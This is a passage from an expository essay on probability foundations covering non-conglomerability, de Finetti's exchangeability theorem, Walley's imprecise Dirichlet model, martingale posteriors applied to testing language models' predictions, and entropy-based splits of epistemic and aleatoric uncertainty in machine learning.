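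This escapes Williamson's argument but apparently not Easwaran's. If every positive price is too high, she should be happy to sell at any positive price, and her opponent can then buy all the tickets for €0.50 in total. She could refuse to add up infinitely many good deals, but that is de Finetti's position, and it would have let her keep a price of €0 in the first place.

Bartha also has to say what equal chances for single tickets imply about infinite sets of tickets. It seems natural to give the odd-numbered tickets a probability of 1/2, and tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on a probability of 1/4. But renumbering the tickets so that the old 1, 5, 9, … became the new 1, 3, 5, … would give those same tickets a probability of 1/2. Bartha concludes that the order of the tickets matters, much as distances matter for a uniform distribution on a line. Shifting the whole sequence or swapping finitely many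 tickets doesn't change his probabilities, but other renumberings may. This weakens the case for the uniform lottery as the neutral opinion, since someone indifferent between any two tickets still has to choose an order before she can give the odd numbers a probability.

### Conglomerability

Suppose a person is about to learn which member of a partition h₁, h₂, … is true. Her probability for an event E is *conglomerable* in that partition if it lies within the range of her conditional probabilities:

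inf P(E given hᵢ) ≤ P(E) ≤ sup P(E given hᵢ).

Here "inf" (infimum) means the greatest lower bound. The condition always holds with finitely many possibilities, because P(E) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities. Countable additivity guarantees it for infinite sequences of possibilities too, but finite additivity alone does not.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, give an example that they attribute to Paul Lévy. It can be put in terms of two infinite lotteries, with one number drawn from each. Anyone who learns the first number becomes certain that the second is higher, since only finitely many numbers are not, and anyone who learns the second becomes certain, for the same reason, that the first is higher. The probability that a person gave beforehand to the second number being higher cannot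 equal both 1 and 0.

Lester Dubins, a mathematician, sent de Finetti a more troubling example. A person gives each of two hypotheses, A and B, a probability of 1/2. A number from 0, 1, 2, … will appear on a screen. If A is true, every number has probability 0, as in de Finetti's lottery. If B is true, number n has probability 2^−(n+1), so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Then

P(n) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2^−(n+1) = 2^−(n+2),

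P(A given n) = (1/2 × 0) / 2^−(n+2) = 0.

This holds for every n. She gives A probability 1/2 now, but knows she will give it 0 as soon as she sees a number, whatever it is. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld later called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion".

An opponent can exploit her with two bets. He sells her a ticket on A for €0.50 before the number appears and buys it back for a cent afterwards. De Finetti's objection to infinite packages of bets has less force here because only two bets take place, although her plans must cover infinitely many possible numbers.

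De Finetti replied that people call such results paradoxical "only until we become accustomed to them". He also proposed that she pick a cut-off in advance, then bet on B if the number is no higher than the cut-off and on A if it is higher. With a cut-off of 9, she wins with probability 1 if A is true and with probability 1 − 1/1024 if B is true, so her overall probability of winning is about 0.9995. If she instead updates by Bayes' rule and always bets on B, her probability of winning is only 1/2.

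De Finetti's betting rule works well by the standards she holds before seeing the number, but it makes the conflict worse. When the screen shows 10, she has to bet on a hypothesis she now gives a probability of 0. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), Howson concluded that people with merely finitely additive probabilities must give up Bayes' rule as a general way to update. By 2024 he considered abandoning the rule "a strategy of despair", since Bayesians think people learn from experience by using it. Dubins's example also seems worse than dilation. In White's example of the painted coin, each single prior for heads was the average of its possible later values, whereas in Dubins's example every possible later value is 0.

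### How often it fails

Dubins's example is not a rare exception. Schervish and his co-authors start from a theorem that splits any finitely additive probability into two parts:

P = (1 − β)P_c + βP_d.

P_c is countably additive, and P_d is *purely finitely additive*, like the uniform lottery. The weight β is the most by which conglomerability can fail in a countable partition. They prove that for any ε > 0, there are an event E and a countable partition for which P(E) exceeds the conditional probability of E given each cell by more than β − ε. In Dubins's example β is 1/2, so the fall from 1/2 to 0 is as large as it could be.

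The theorem assumes that the events form a σ-field, so any countable union of events is also an event. It also assumes that P takes infinitely many values. Schervish and colleagues prove a similar result for probabilities with finitely many values, using conditional probabilities on events of probability 0. Under these conditions, anyone who gives up countable additivity has to accept at least one foregone conclusion.

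In *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, Stewart and Nielsen (2021) argue that Easwaran's Comparative Principle will not persuade people who already reject conglomerability, because the principle is a stronger requirement. They prove that it is strictly stronger for a partition whose members all have positive probability.

The charge of arbitrariness also returns. The sequel to *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability*, *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016), finds similar failures for countably additive probabilities in uncountable partitions. This result uses de Finetti's and Dubins's theory of conditional probability and some technical assumptions. Stewart and Nielsen note that Kolmogorov's theory avoids these failures but has problems of its own, such as the Borel paradox, in which the probability conditional on an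 event of probability 0 depends on how one describes the event. Countable additivity therefore removes the oddities that arise when a person can list the possible observations, but not every oddity of infinite sets.

### Walley and Williams

Walley made conglomerability part of coherence, and Williams did not. In *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017) trace the difference to infinite sums of gambles. Suppose a person would accept a gamble after learning which member of a partition is true, whichever member that is. Walley thinks she should accept it now, because only one member will turn out to be true. Williams requires her to accept a sum of acceptable gambles only if the sum is finite.

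Suppose the person in Dubins's example is offered a gamble that pays her €0.10 if A is false and loses her €0.90 if A is true. She would accept it after seeing the number, whatever it is, but before she sees it the gamble's expected value is 1/2 × 0.10 − 1/2 × 0.90 = −€0.40. Her opinions are incoherent under Walley's theory but permitted under Williams's.

If a person has a single prevision for every bounded gamble and her probabilities take infinitely many values, she satisfies Walley's conglomerability condition for every partition exactly when her probabilities are countably additive. But someone with separate buying and selling prices can treat the tickets in the infinite lottery alike without breaking the condition. She can refuse to pay anything for any ticket and refuse to sell one for less than €1. These prices, €0 and €1, are the lowest and highest expected values of a ticket over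 all countably additive distributions. They are neutral between the tickets but give very little information, and they do not commit her to thinking the tickets equally likely.

Imprecise prices can satisfy Walley's condition even when they are built from precise previsions that are not conglomerable. Walley gives an example with two previsions over the positive and negative whole numbers, each of which gives the positive numbers and the negative numbers a total probability of 1/2. The first gives each positive number n a probability of 2^−(n+1) and spreads the other half evenly over the negative numbers, so each of those gets 0. The second gives each negative number −n a probability of 3^−n and spreads the other half evenly over the positive numbers. Suppose a person learns only that the number is either n or −n. She becomes certain that it is positive under the first prevision and certain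 that it is negative under the second, so neither prevision is conglomerable. The lower prevision that takes the smaller of their two values for each gamble does satisfy Walley's condition, because a gamble is acceptable given every pair only if it never loses, and she should accept such a gamble even before learning the pair.

No single prevision in this credal set is conglomerable, so one cannot always think of a conglomerable lower prevision as a set of conglomerable opinions. Requiring conglomerability also makes natural extension harder. Berti and colleagues report that someone's prices may have no smallest conglomerable extension, and that there is no easy way to compute one when it exists.

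### Howson's weaker rule

In his posthumous 2024 paper, Howson looked for a rule that would block Dubins's example without assuming full countable additivity. His *C-minus* rule applies only to certainties: if each proposition in an infinite sequence has probability 1, then so does the proposition that they are all true.

C-minus rules out de Finetti's lottery. Each ticket has probability 1 of losing, so by C-minus it is certain that every ticket loses, but it is also certain that one wins. C-minus rules out Dubins's example in a similar way. For each n, the proposition "if n appears, A is false" has probability 1. By C-minus, the probability that all these propositions are true is also 1. Since some number must appear, A must have probability 0 from the start.

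Howson defends the rule as a principle of logic, since certainty should carry over from premises to whatever follows from them. In ordinary first-order logic, finite additivity guarantees this, because any consequence of infinitely many premises follows from finitely many of them. But probability theory also deals with infinite combinations of events, for which finite additivity is not enough.

The rule has an attractive justification, but a small change to Dubins's example gets around it. Suppose that, if A is true, number n has a probability of 0.01 × 2^−(n+1), and the remaining 0.99 is spread evenly as in the lottery. Then

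P(A given n) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.0099

for every n. The person knows that her probability for A will fall from 1/2 to about 0.01 whatever she sees. C-minus does not object, because every combination of a hypothesis and a number now has positive probability, so nothing short of the whole set of combinations has probability 1. Countable additivity does object, because the probabilities of the numbers given A add up to only 0.01.

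Some philosophers instead give every ticket the same *infinitesimal* probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Howson cites Alexander Pruss's finding that this brings back Dubins's problem, except that the probability of A falls to an infinitesimal instead of to 0. Howson leaves open whether to adopt countable additivity in full. The modified example is a good reason to do so for anyone who finds the original unacceptable.

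### What countable additivity buys

The best-known result that relies on countable additivity is the *strong law of large numbers*, which implies that the proportion of heads in repeated tosses of a fair coin converges to 1/2 with probability 1. Finite additivity is enough for many similar statements. For example, after a million tosses, the proportion of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51 with a probability of at least 0.9975. There is also a number of tosses after which the proportion will very probably stay in that range until toss M, and the same number works for every M, however large. Countable additivity is needed to conclude that the proportion will very probably stay there forever. De Finetti thought the finite versions were strong enough.

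Countable additivity also limits how sceptical a person can be about general claims. Bartha discusses an example from the philosopher Kevin Kelly, in which someone receives an endless stream of digits, each either 1 or 0. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every digit will be 1. If the hypothesis is false, there is a first 0, and she has to spread the other 1/2 over the positions where it could appear.

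Countable additivity makes her put nearly all of that 1/2 on some finite stretch of the sequence. If she gives the first 0 a probability of 2^−(n+1) of coming at place n, then after k digits that are all 1 her probability for the hypothesis is

1 / (1 + 2^−k),

which is already about 0.999 after ten digits. If she spreads the 1/2 evenly, as in de Finetti's lottery, she remains at 1/2 however many 1s she sees.

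Kelly objected that the axiom favours early counterexamples without justification. Bartha replies that her ignorance does not justify the even spread either. As far as she knows, lottery tickets are all alike, but the possible places for the first 0 are not, because a first 0 at place 100 requires ninety-nine 1s before it and a first 0 at place 1 requires none. The reply shows that she need not be so sceptical, but not that it would be incoherent to be. Convergence theorems cannot settle the matter. As Howson notes, they rely on the axiom, so citing the agreement they derive as evidence for it would beg the question.

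### The bearing on machine learning

Machine learning normally uses Kolmogorov's measure-theoretic probability, which includes countable additivity. Often this makes no difference, because finite and countable additivity are equivalent when there are only finitely many outcomes, as when a program assigns each image one of ten labels.

Finite and countable additivity can differ when a model parameter has infinitely many possible values. Suppose a program sorts customers into groups, and its designer does not want to favour any particular number of groups. A uniform prior over all the positive whole numbers would be de Finetti's lottery. Countable additivity forbids it, and Schervish and colleagues note that many Bayesians regard only countably additive probabilities as "proper". Dubins's example shows what can go wrong if such distributions are allowed. If A and B are rival models and the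 number on the screen is the data, model A spreads its probability so thinly that any number will refute it. One observation would remove all uncertainty about which model is right, but only because it would favour B whatever the number was.

The additivity rule also affects how programs make predictions. A Bayesian program usually computes its predictive distribution by averaging the predictions for all possible parameter values, weighted by the probability of each value. A probability is *disintegrable* in a partition if averaging the conditional probabilities in this way always recovers it. Without countable additivity, the averaging can fail to recover it. In Dubins's example, the conditional probability of A given each number is 0, so any average of these values is 0, although A has probability 1/2.

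The choice between finite and countable additivity also affects claims about unlimited data. Researchers expect epistemic uncertainty to shrink as data accumulate, but in Kelly's example a person who spreads her probability evenly stays at 1/2 forever. In practice, a program processes a finite amount of data and stores its parameters with limited precision. A 32-bit number has at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. The two rules therefore differ in the mathematical theory of a model but agree on the finite set of values that a computer can store.

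The choice of additivity rule does not separate epistemic probability from epistemic uncertainty. A countably additive posterior can express a person's degrees of belief, and de Finetti objected only to requiring everyone's beliefs to take that form. Walley required conglomerability and still interpreted probabilities as commitments to bet. The two notions also differ in finite cases, where the additivity rules agree, such as the untested coin, which had three possible chances of heads and two possible results on the next toss.

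## Exchangeability: from beliefs about observations to an unknown chance

De Finetti denied that chances exist, so he could not say, as most people would, that learning about the untested coin means estimating its fixed but unknown chance of heads. He had to explain how a person learns from tosses using only her opinions about tosses. His explanation relies on *exchangeability*, the judgement that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability.

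### When order does not matter

Someone who judges three tosses exchangeable gives heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads the same probability. She will swap a ticket on one of these sequences for a ticket on another at no charge. An infinite series of tosses is exchangeable for her if every finite set of tosses in it is.

Exchangeable tosses need not be independent. The person who earlier put 1/3 on each of three possible chances of heads, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, has an exchangeable opinion, but she gives two heads a probability of 7/24 rather than the 1/4 that independence would imply. Seeing one head therefore raises her probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 7/12. If she thought the tosses were independent, with a probability of 1/2 for heads each time, she would still say 1/2 after a hundred heads in a row.

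De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2009), in *Exchangeable lower previsions*, say that a judgement of exchangeability makes sense when there is evidence that physically similar processes produce the results. It suits patients in a randomised trial, but not daily temperatures in spring, which tend to rise.

### The representation theorem

If a person's opinion about a finite series of N tosses is exchangeable, she considers every sequence with the same number of heads equally probable. Given that K of the tosses land heads, her probabilities are the same as for drawing every ball, without replacement, from an urn with K balls marked "heads" and N − K marked "tails". Her whole opinion is therefore determined by N + 1 probabilities, one for each possible value of K.

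De Finetti's *representation theorem* covers endless series. If a person's opinion about such a series is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers θ from 0 to 1 for which, whatever n and h are,

P(a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dμ(θ).

Someone would calculate the right-hand side if she believed that the coin had a fixed chance θ and that the tosses were independent given θ, and if she had prior μ for θ. A person with exchangeable opinions therefore bets exactly as if she held these beliefs and this prior, even if she has never thought about chances.

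The reason is that we can treat the first few tosses as draws without replacement from an urn that holds a much longer series. When the urn is large, such draws are almost the same as draws with replacement, as the table shows for an urn in which half the balls are marked heads.

| Balls in the urn | Probability that the first two are heads |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2222 |
| 100 | 0.2475 |
| 1,000 | 0.2497 |
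| Any number, with replacement | 0.25 |

As N grows, the fraction of heads in the urn, K/N, takes the role of θ. Her probabilities for short sequences must stay the same however long a series she imagines them in, so her distribution for K/N converges. The limit is μ, which is therefore her opinion about the long-run frequency of heads.

The theorem fails for finite series. Suppose a person is certain that two tosses will give exactly one head, and thinks either order equally likely. Her opinion is exchangeable, but no μ reproduces it, because giving two heads probability 0 requires θ to be 0, and giving two tails probability 0 requires θ to be 1. Averaging over θ can never make a head on one toss lower the probability of a head on the other, whereas drawing without replacement from a small urn makes a repeat of the same colour less likely. The failure matters less in longer series. If her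 two tosses are the start of an exchangeable series of 100, and heads has probability 1/2 for her, then two heads must have a probability of at least about 0.2475.

### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose a person thinks every number of heads in a series equally probable, however long the series is. In ten tosses there are 11 possible numbers of heads, and seven heads can come in 120 orders, so each particular sequence with seven heads has probability 1/11 × 1/120 = 1/1320. In eleven tosses there are 12 possible numbers, and eight heads can come in 165 orders, so each particular sequence has probability 1/12 × 1/165 = 1/1980. If she has seen seven heads in ten tosses, her probability that the next toss lands heads is therefore

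(1/1980) / (1/1320) = 8/12.

The calculation does not use the concept of chance. Her opinion corresponds to a uniform μ, and someone who believes in chances and starts from a uniform prior gets the same answer. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, calls formulas of this kind rules of succession and notes that Laplace calculated the probability of tomorrow's sunrise this way.

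As she sees more tosses, her distribution over θ narrows. Its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.29 at the start, 0.13 after seven heads in ten tosses, and 0.014 after 700 heads in 1,000. This spread looks like epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce. But her probability of heads after 1,000 tosses is still about 0.7, and further tosses won't take it to 1 if heads keeps coming up 70% of the time. The uncertainty that remains about the next toss looks like aleatoric uncertainty.

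De Finetti can describe both using only her opinions about tosses. By the theorem, the variance of θ (the square of its standard deviation) equals P(two heads) − P(heads)². The three coins introduced at the start differ in exactly this quantity.

| Coin | P(heads) | P(two heads) | Variance of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and fair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Untested, with a uniform prior | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 |
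| Two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The spread over the "unknown chance" thus measures how much she thinks she can learn about one toss from another. Anyone can find it by asking her for two prices.

### Is the chance real?

On the opposing reading, the coin has a tendency to land heads whether or not anyone has opinions about it, and μ describes what a person believes about that tendency. Bernard likewise treats θ as an unknown long-run frequency and calls only the probabilities for θ and for future data epistemic. Fowlie uses the representation theorem to connect chance and belief, and reaches the same rule as the Principal Principle for someone who knows only the chance and considers the trials exchangeable.

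The theorem cannot settle the matter, because it shows only that two descriptions lead to the same bets. De Cooman and colleagues write that it has lent "some support" to the claim that statistics can do without chances, and they refer readers to Walley's criticism of that claim. De Finetti takes it as given that order does not matter, whereas believers in chance can explain this by saying that the coin keeps the same chance from toss to toss.

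They can also say that a person with no epistemic uncertainty is mistaken. Suppose someone is sure that θ is 1/2. Her distribution over θ has no spread, so she will stay at 1/2 even after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. If the coin's real chance is 0.7, her opinion is false. De Finetti can call her stubborn or careless but not wrong about θ, because in his view the coin has no real chance. Someone can lack epistemic uncertainty, in this mathematical sense, because she is dogmatic and not because she knows the chance.

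Suppose a hundred tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. Someone with an exchangeable opinion can take account only of the number of heads, which is 50. With a uniform μ, she gives heads on the next toss a probability of 51/102, or 1/2, while almost anyone else would expect the pattern to continue. De Finetti could reply that she was never certain that order was irrelevant and should have allowed for patterns from the start. But an opinion that allows for patterns is not exchangeable, so the theorem no longer applies to it as a whole. Believers in chance who update by Bayes' rule also have to give patterns some prior probability. The example therefore counts against adopting exchangeability by default more than against de Finetti's view of chance.

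### Where the additivity dispute disappears

De Finetti required only finite additivity, yet the theorem gives a person a countably additive μ. An example shows how this can happen. De Finetti's infinite lottery picks a number n, and somebody then makes a coin whose chance of heads, θ, is 1/2 + 1/(2n). The person is certain that n will exceed any number she names, so she is also certain that θ will differ from 1/2 by less than any positive amount she names. Her probabilities for any finite number of tosses are therefore exactly those for a fair coin, even though she is certain that θ is not 1/2.

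Her prices for bets on finitely many tosses fix the expected value of every polynomial in θ, such as θ²(1 − θ) for heads-heads-tails. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function of θ arbitrarily closely, so her prices also fix the expected values of continuous functions. Her prices do not fix her probability for an event such as "θ is exactly 1/2", because the payoff of a bet on it jumps at that point. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz explain in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities* that, by a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, exactly one of the finitely additive opinions about θ that fit her prices is countably additive on the usual events. In the lottery example, that opinion gives probability 1 to a chance of exactly 1/2.

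A person can therefore reject countable additivity and still use the same μ as someone who accepts it for any bet that finitely many tosses can settle. The choice matters only for claims that nobody could ever check, such as the claim that the long-run frequency is exactly 1/2.

### Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model

In Walley's theory, a person judges tosses exchangeable if she is willing to swap any gamble on them for the same gamble with the tosses rearranged. Giving every sequence the same lower and upper probability is not enough. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses may give both heads-tails and tails-heads a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, yet refuse to swap a bet on one for the same bet on the other. De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda show that a person's lower prevision is exchangeable exactly when every prevision in her credal set is.

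To get useful numbers, she also has to choose the credal set. Walley (1996), in a different paper from the one on expert systems, proposed the *imprecise Dirichlet model* for people who start with no information about the proportions. For a coin, it uses the priors from Bradley's example, with a fixed stubbornness s instead of a limit of 2. After h heads in n tosses, the bounds on the probability of heads become

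h / (n + s) and (h + s) / (n + s).

With s = 2, the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1 before any toss and from 7/12 to 9/12 after seven heads in ten tosses. The uniform prior gives 8/12, the midpoint. After n tosses the width of the interval is s/(n + s), so s tosses halve the initial imprecision.

Walley's main example is a bag of marbles of unknown colours, from which someone has drawn blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a uniform prior, the probability that the next marble is red depends on how the person lists the possible colours. It is 2/8 if the list is red and not red, 2/9 if it is red, blue and green, and 2/17 if it has eleven colours. In Walley's model with s = 2, the probability ranges from 1/8 to 3/8 whichever list the person uses.

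The choice of s matters a good deal with little data, as the intervals after seven heads in ten tosses show.

| s | Lower probability of heads | Upper probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

If s is close to 0, a single head makes a person nearly certain that the next toss will be heads. If s has no upper limit, she never learns, which is the problem of belief inertia. Bernard reports that the values usually suggested for s are 1 and 2. One argument for setting s to at least 1 comes from significance tests. If a process succeeds eight times in ten and a researcher tests the hypothesis that its chance of success is at most 1/2, the standard methods give p-values from 11/1024 to 56/1024 (about 0.011 to 0.055), depending on when she planned to stop and how she counts ties. Some of these p-values fall below the conventional threshold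 of 0.05 and others do not. With s = 1, the lower and upper probabilities of the hypothesis are exactly the two ends of this range.

This is a good reason to want the interval to be at least that wide, but it does not make s = 2 safe in every application. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) objects that s = 2 gives too much weight to an absence of failures. Suppose engineers judge the probability that a part will fail in a trial to be between 0.01 and 0.05. Ten trials without a failure would be unsurprising, but with s = 2 they would reduce both bounds to a sixth of their original values. The paper recommends using a range of values for s, which also makes the interval widen when the data conflict with the engineers' earlier judgement.

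A more serious difficulty arises if observers sometimes misread results. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, prove that if any outcome can be mistaken for any other, however rarely, the model's interval stays at 0 to 1 no matter how many observations are made. With s = 2 and perfect observation, two heads in two tosses give an interval for heads from 0.5 to 1, but even the smallest possibility of error widens it to 0 to 1. The set includes priors that give tails a probability close to 1, and someone with such a prior would attribute both heads to misreading. In an example with 35 observations and a 20% error rate, Piatti and colleagues find that the upper probability comes from starting probabilities above 0.99999. Excluding such extreme priors would solve the problem, but a person who excludes them can no longer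 claim to have started from complete ignorance.

### Parameters as unseen data

Some statisticians have turned de Finetti's emphasis on observations into a method of calculation. In *Martingale posterior distributions*, Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021) argue that people are uncertain about a parameter because they have not seen all the data. Someone who had seen every toss of a coin would know the long-run frequency of heads. Their method therefore starts from predictions of future data and derives the uncertainty about the parameter from those predictions.

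For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the procedure is as follows.

1. Simulate the next toss, with a probability of 8/12 for heads.
2. Update the prediction as if the toss were real, to 9/13 after heads or 8/13 after tails.
3. Repeat for thousands of tosses, and record the proportion of heads.
4. Start again from the original ten tosses, many times over.

The recorded proportions vary from run to run, and their distribution approaches the posterior for θ that Bayes' rule gives with a uniform prior. A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 guarantees this agreement. Fong and colleagues also illustrate it by estimating an average from ten measurements. They simulate 1,000 more measurements many times, and the distribution of the resulting averages closely matches the usual posterior.

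The method does not require a prior or even exchangeability. It does require that the predictions form a *martingale*, meaning that a person's present prediction equals the average of the predictions she expects to make after the next observation. For the coin,

8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12.

Fong and colleagues call the resulting distribution a *martingale posterior*. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) later applied the idea to event rates, and *Model-free Bayesian Clustering and Multimodal Posterior Summarisation* (2026) applied it to grouping data.

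De Finetti called parameters "metaphysical", so he might have welcomed a method that doesn't use a prior over them. But the simulated data come from the prediction rule itself. If that rule is overconfident, the simulated futures will be too similar to one another, and the distribution over the parameter will be too narrow.

### Testing language models for coherence

The method needs only a source of predictions, so researchers can apply it to large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. In *in-context learning*, a user puts examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern without further training. Several researchers have suggested that this amounts to Bayesian updating. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by checking whether the predictions form a martingale.

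In one experiment, Falck and colleagues gave the models 50 coin tosses, with a chance of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had them generate more. With 25-toss continuations, most results were within the range for a Bayesian with a uniform prior, though GPT-4's often were not. With 100-toss continuations, more of the models drifted from their original predictions. They call this "introspective hallucination", because a model changes its average prediction after reading only its own output. They also measured epistemic uncertainty by the spread between continuations. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it shrank more slowly with extra data than it would for a Bayesian.

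These models are several generations old, and coin tosses are an artificial task for them. Their failures still show that a program can predict the next toss sensibly without having a stable probability distribution over θ. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that such failures rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argues that researchers should measure how much they reduce accuracy, which may be only a little.

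In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary task, having Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. The average probability it gave each option drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a martingale must have a constant average, but that a constant average does not prove a sequence is a martingale.

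They treat the distribution of the final probabilities as the model's epistemic uncertainty about the question. This stretches the original idea, in which a simulated toss stands in for a real toss that someone could make and lose a bet on. A repeated answer doesn't stand in for any further observation, because the question has one correct answer and answering again gives the model no new information about it. The spread may therefore measure how strongly the model's answers depend on its earlier ones, rather than how much they would change with more information.

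## How machine learning defines and computes epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers have to specify what a program should learn, what data it learns from, and which models it can choose before they can quantify the part of a prediction's uncertainty that more information could remove. Most start from *supervised learning*, in which a program learns from examples with the right answers.

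### What a program can fail to know

*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for physicists, begins with the example of a particle detector. Electrons and protons deposit energy in the detector's sensors, and physicists want a program that can tell the two apart by their energy patterns. They have no explicit formula for these patterns, but they can simulate both kinds of particle to produce a *training set* of correctly labeled patterns.

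In general, each input x (here a pattern) comes with an outcome y (here a label), and an unknown probability distribution generates the pairs. The program selects a model from some class, such as all neural networks of a certain design. A *loss function* scores the model's predictions against the outcomes. Ideally, the program would select the model with the lowest average loss over the unknown distribution, but in practice it can only aim for a low average loss on the training set.

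Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide the uncertainty about a prediction according to where it comes from:

| Gap | Name | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Between the best possible prediction from x and the actual outcome | | Aleatoric |
| Between the best possible predictor and the best model in the class | Model uncertainty | Epistemic |
| Between the best model in the class and the model the program selected | Approximation uncertainty | Epistemic |

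Aleatoric uncertainty arises here because an electron and a proton can leave the same pattern, so even someone who knew the whole distribution could give only a probability. Model uncertainty arises if, for example, the class contains only straight boundaries between electrons and protons but the best boundary is curved. Approximation uncertainty arises because the training set is finite. A good learning method removes approximation uncertainty as the training set grows without limit, but the model uncertainty in this example remains because the class still contains only straight boundaries.

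Researchers usually ignore model uncertainty and assume that the class contains the best possible predictor. To measure model uncertainty, they would have to compare all the classes they might have used, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider impractical. The assumption is fairly safe for large neural networks, because they can approximate almost any pattern. But such a flexible class leaves a lot of approximation uncertainty, especially where data are sparse. The usual measures of epistemic uncertainty cover only approximation uncertainty.

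### Moving uncertainty from one category to the other

Suppose a program predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that many houses with the same price and area will have different outcomes, so aleatoric uncertainty is high. Adding the location as an input can explain much of the difference, but learning how location affects sales takes more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that adding inputs lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty.

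A bag of coins gives an extreme example of the same effect. Half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, and someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it and puts it back. A program that receives only the results can learn that half of them are heads, and further results will not improve its predictions. All the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Now suppose that the two kinds of coin have different colours, and that the program also receives the colour of each coin but is not told which kind has which colour. The probability of heads on the first toss is still 1/2, but the uncertainty is now entirely epistemic, because the program can learn from a single toss which colour has two heads and which has two tails.

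Changing the class of models can also change how much uncertainty is attributed to noise in the data. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained neural networks of different widths. The narrowest, with one or two hidden units, gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities, and more data did not reduce this excess. An observer would have attributed it to noise in the data, but it disappeared with wider networks.

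A larger hypothesis class can instead add epistemic uncertainty. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, all the positive cases are known to lie inside some rectangle and all the negative cases outside it. The data determine the labels of two out of three new cases if the rectangle has to be upright, but none of them if it may be tilted.

These shifts mean that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the set-up. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates uncertainty that is irreducible only for a chosen model from uncertainty built into a physical theory. Both count as aleatoric, and the standard formulas do not distinguish between them.

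### Entropy and information gain

The most common formulas use *entropy*, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

The entropy of a coin toss is 1 bit if heads has probability 1/2, about 0.47 bits if it has probability 0.9, and 0 if the result is certain.

Suppose a program has a posterior distribution over a model parameter θ. Researchers call the entropy of its predictive distribution, the average over all values of θ, the total uncertainty. If someone revealed θ, only the entropy of the prediction for that value would remain. The expected value of this remaining entropy is the standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty:

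H[p(y given x)] = E H[p(y given x, θ)] + I(y; θ).

Here E is an average over the posterior for θ. The last term, I(y; θ), is the *mutual information* between the outcome and the parameter. On average, learning θ would reduce the entropy of the prediction by this amount. Seeing the outcome would reduce the entropy of the distribution over θ by the same average amount, so it is also called *expected information gain*. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this as arguably the most common entropy-based approach in machine learning.

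For the three coins from the start, the total is always 1 bit, because heads always has probability 1/2. The expected entropy differs. It is 1 bit for the fair coin, since θ is certain to be 1/2, and 0 for the trick coin, since θ is either 0 or 1. For the untested coin with a uniform prior, it is

∫ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72.

| Coin | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
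|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Untested, with a uniform prior | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same calculation shows how the figures for the untested coin change as tosses come in.

| Tosses seen | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| One head | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
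| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.0007 |

The epistemic part shrinks towards zero, as the definition requires. The aleatoric part rises from 0.72 to 0.88 bits, although the coin has not changed, because this value is also an estimate that improves with data.

### The variance version

When the outcome is a number, such as a temperature, researchers usually split the variance instead:

Var(y) = E[Var(y given θ)] + Var(E[y given θ]).

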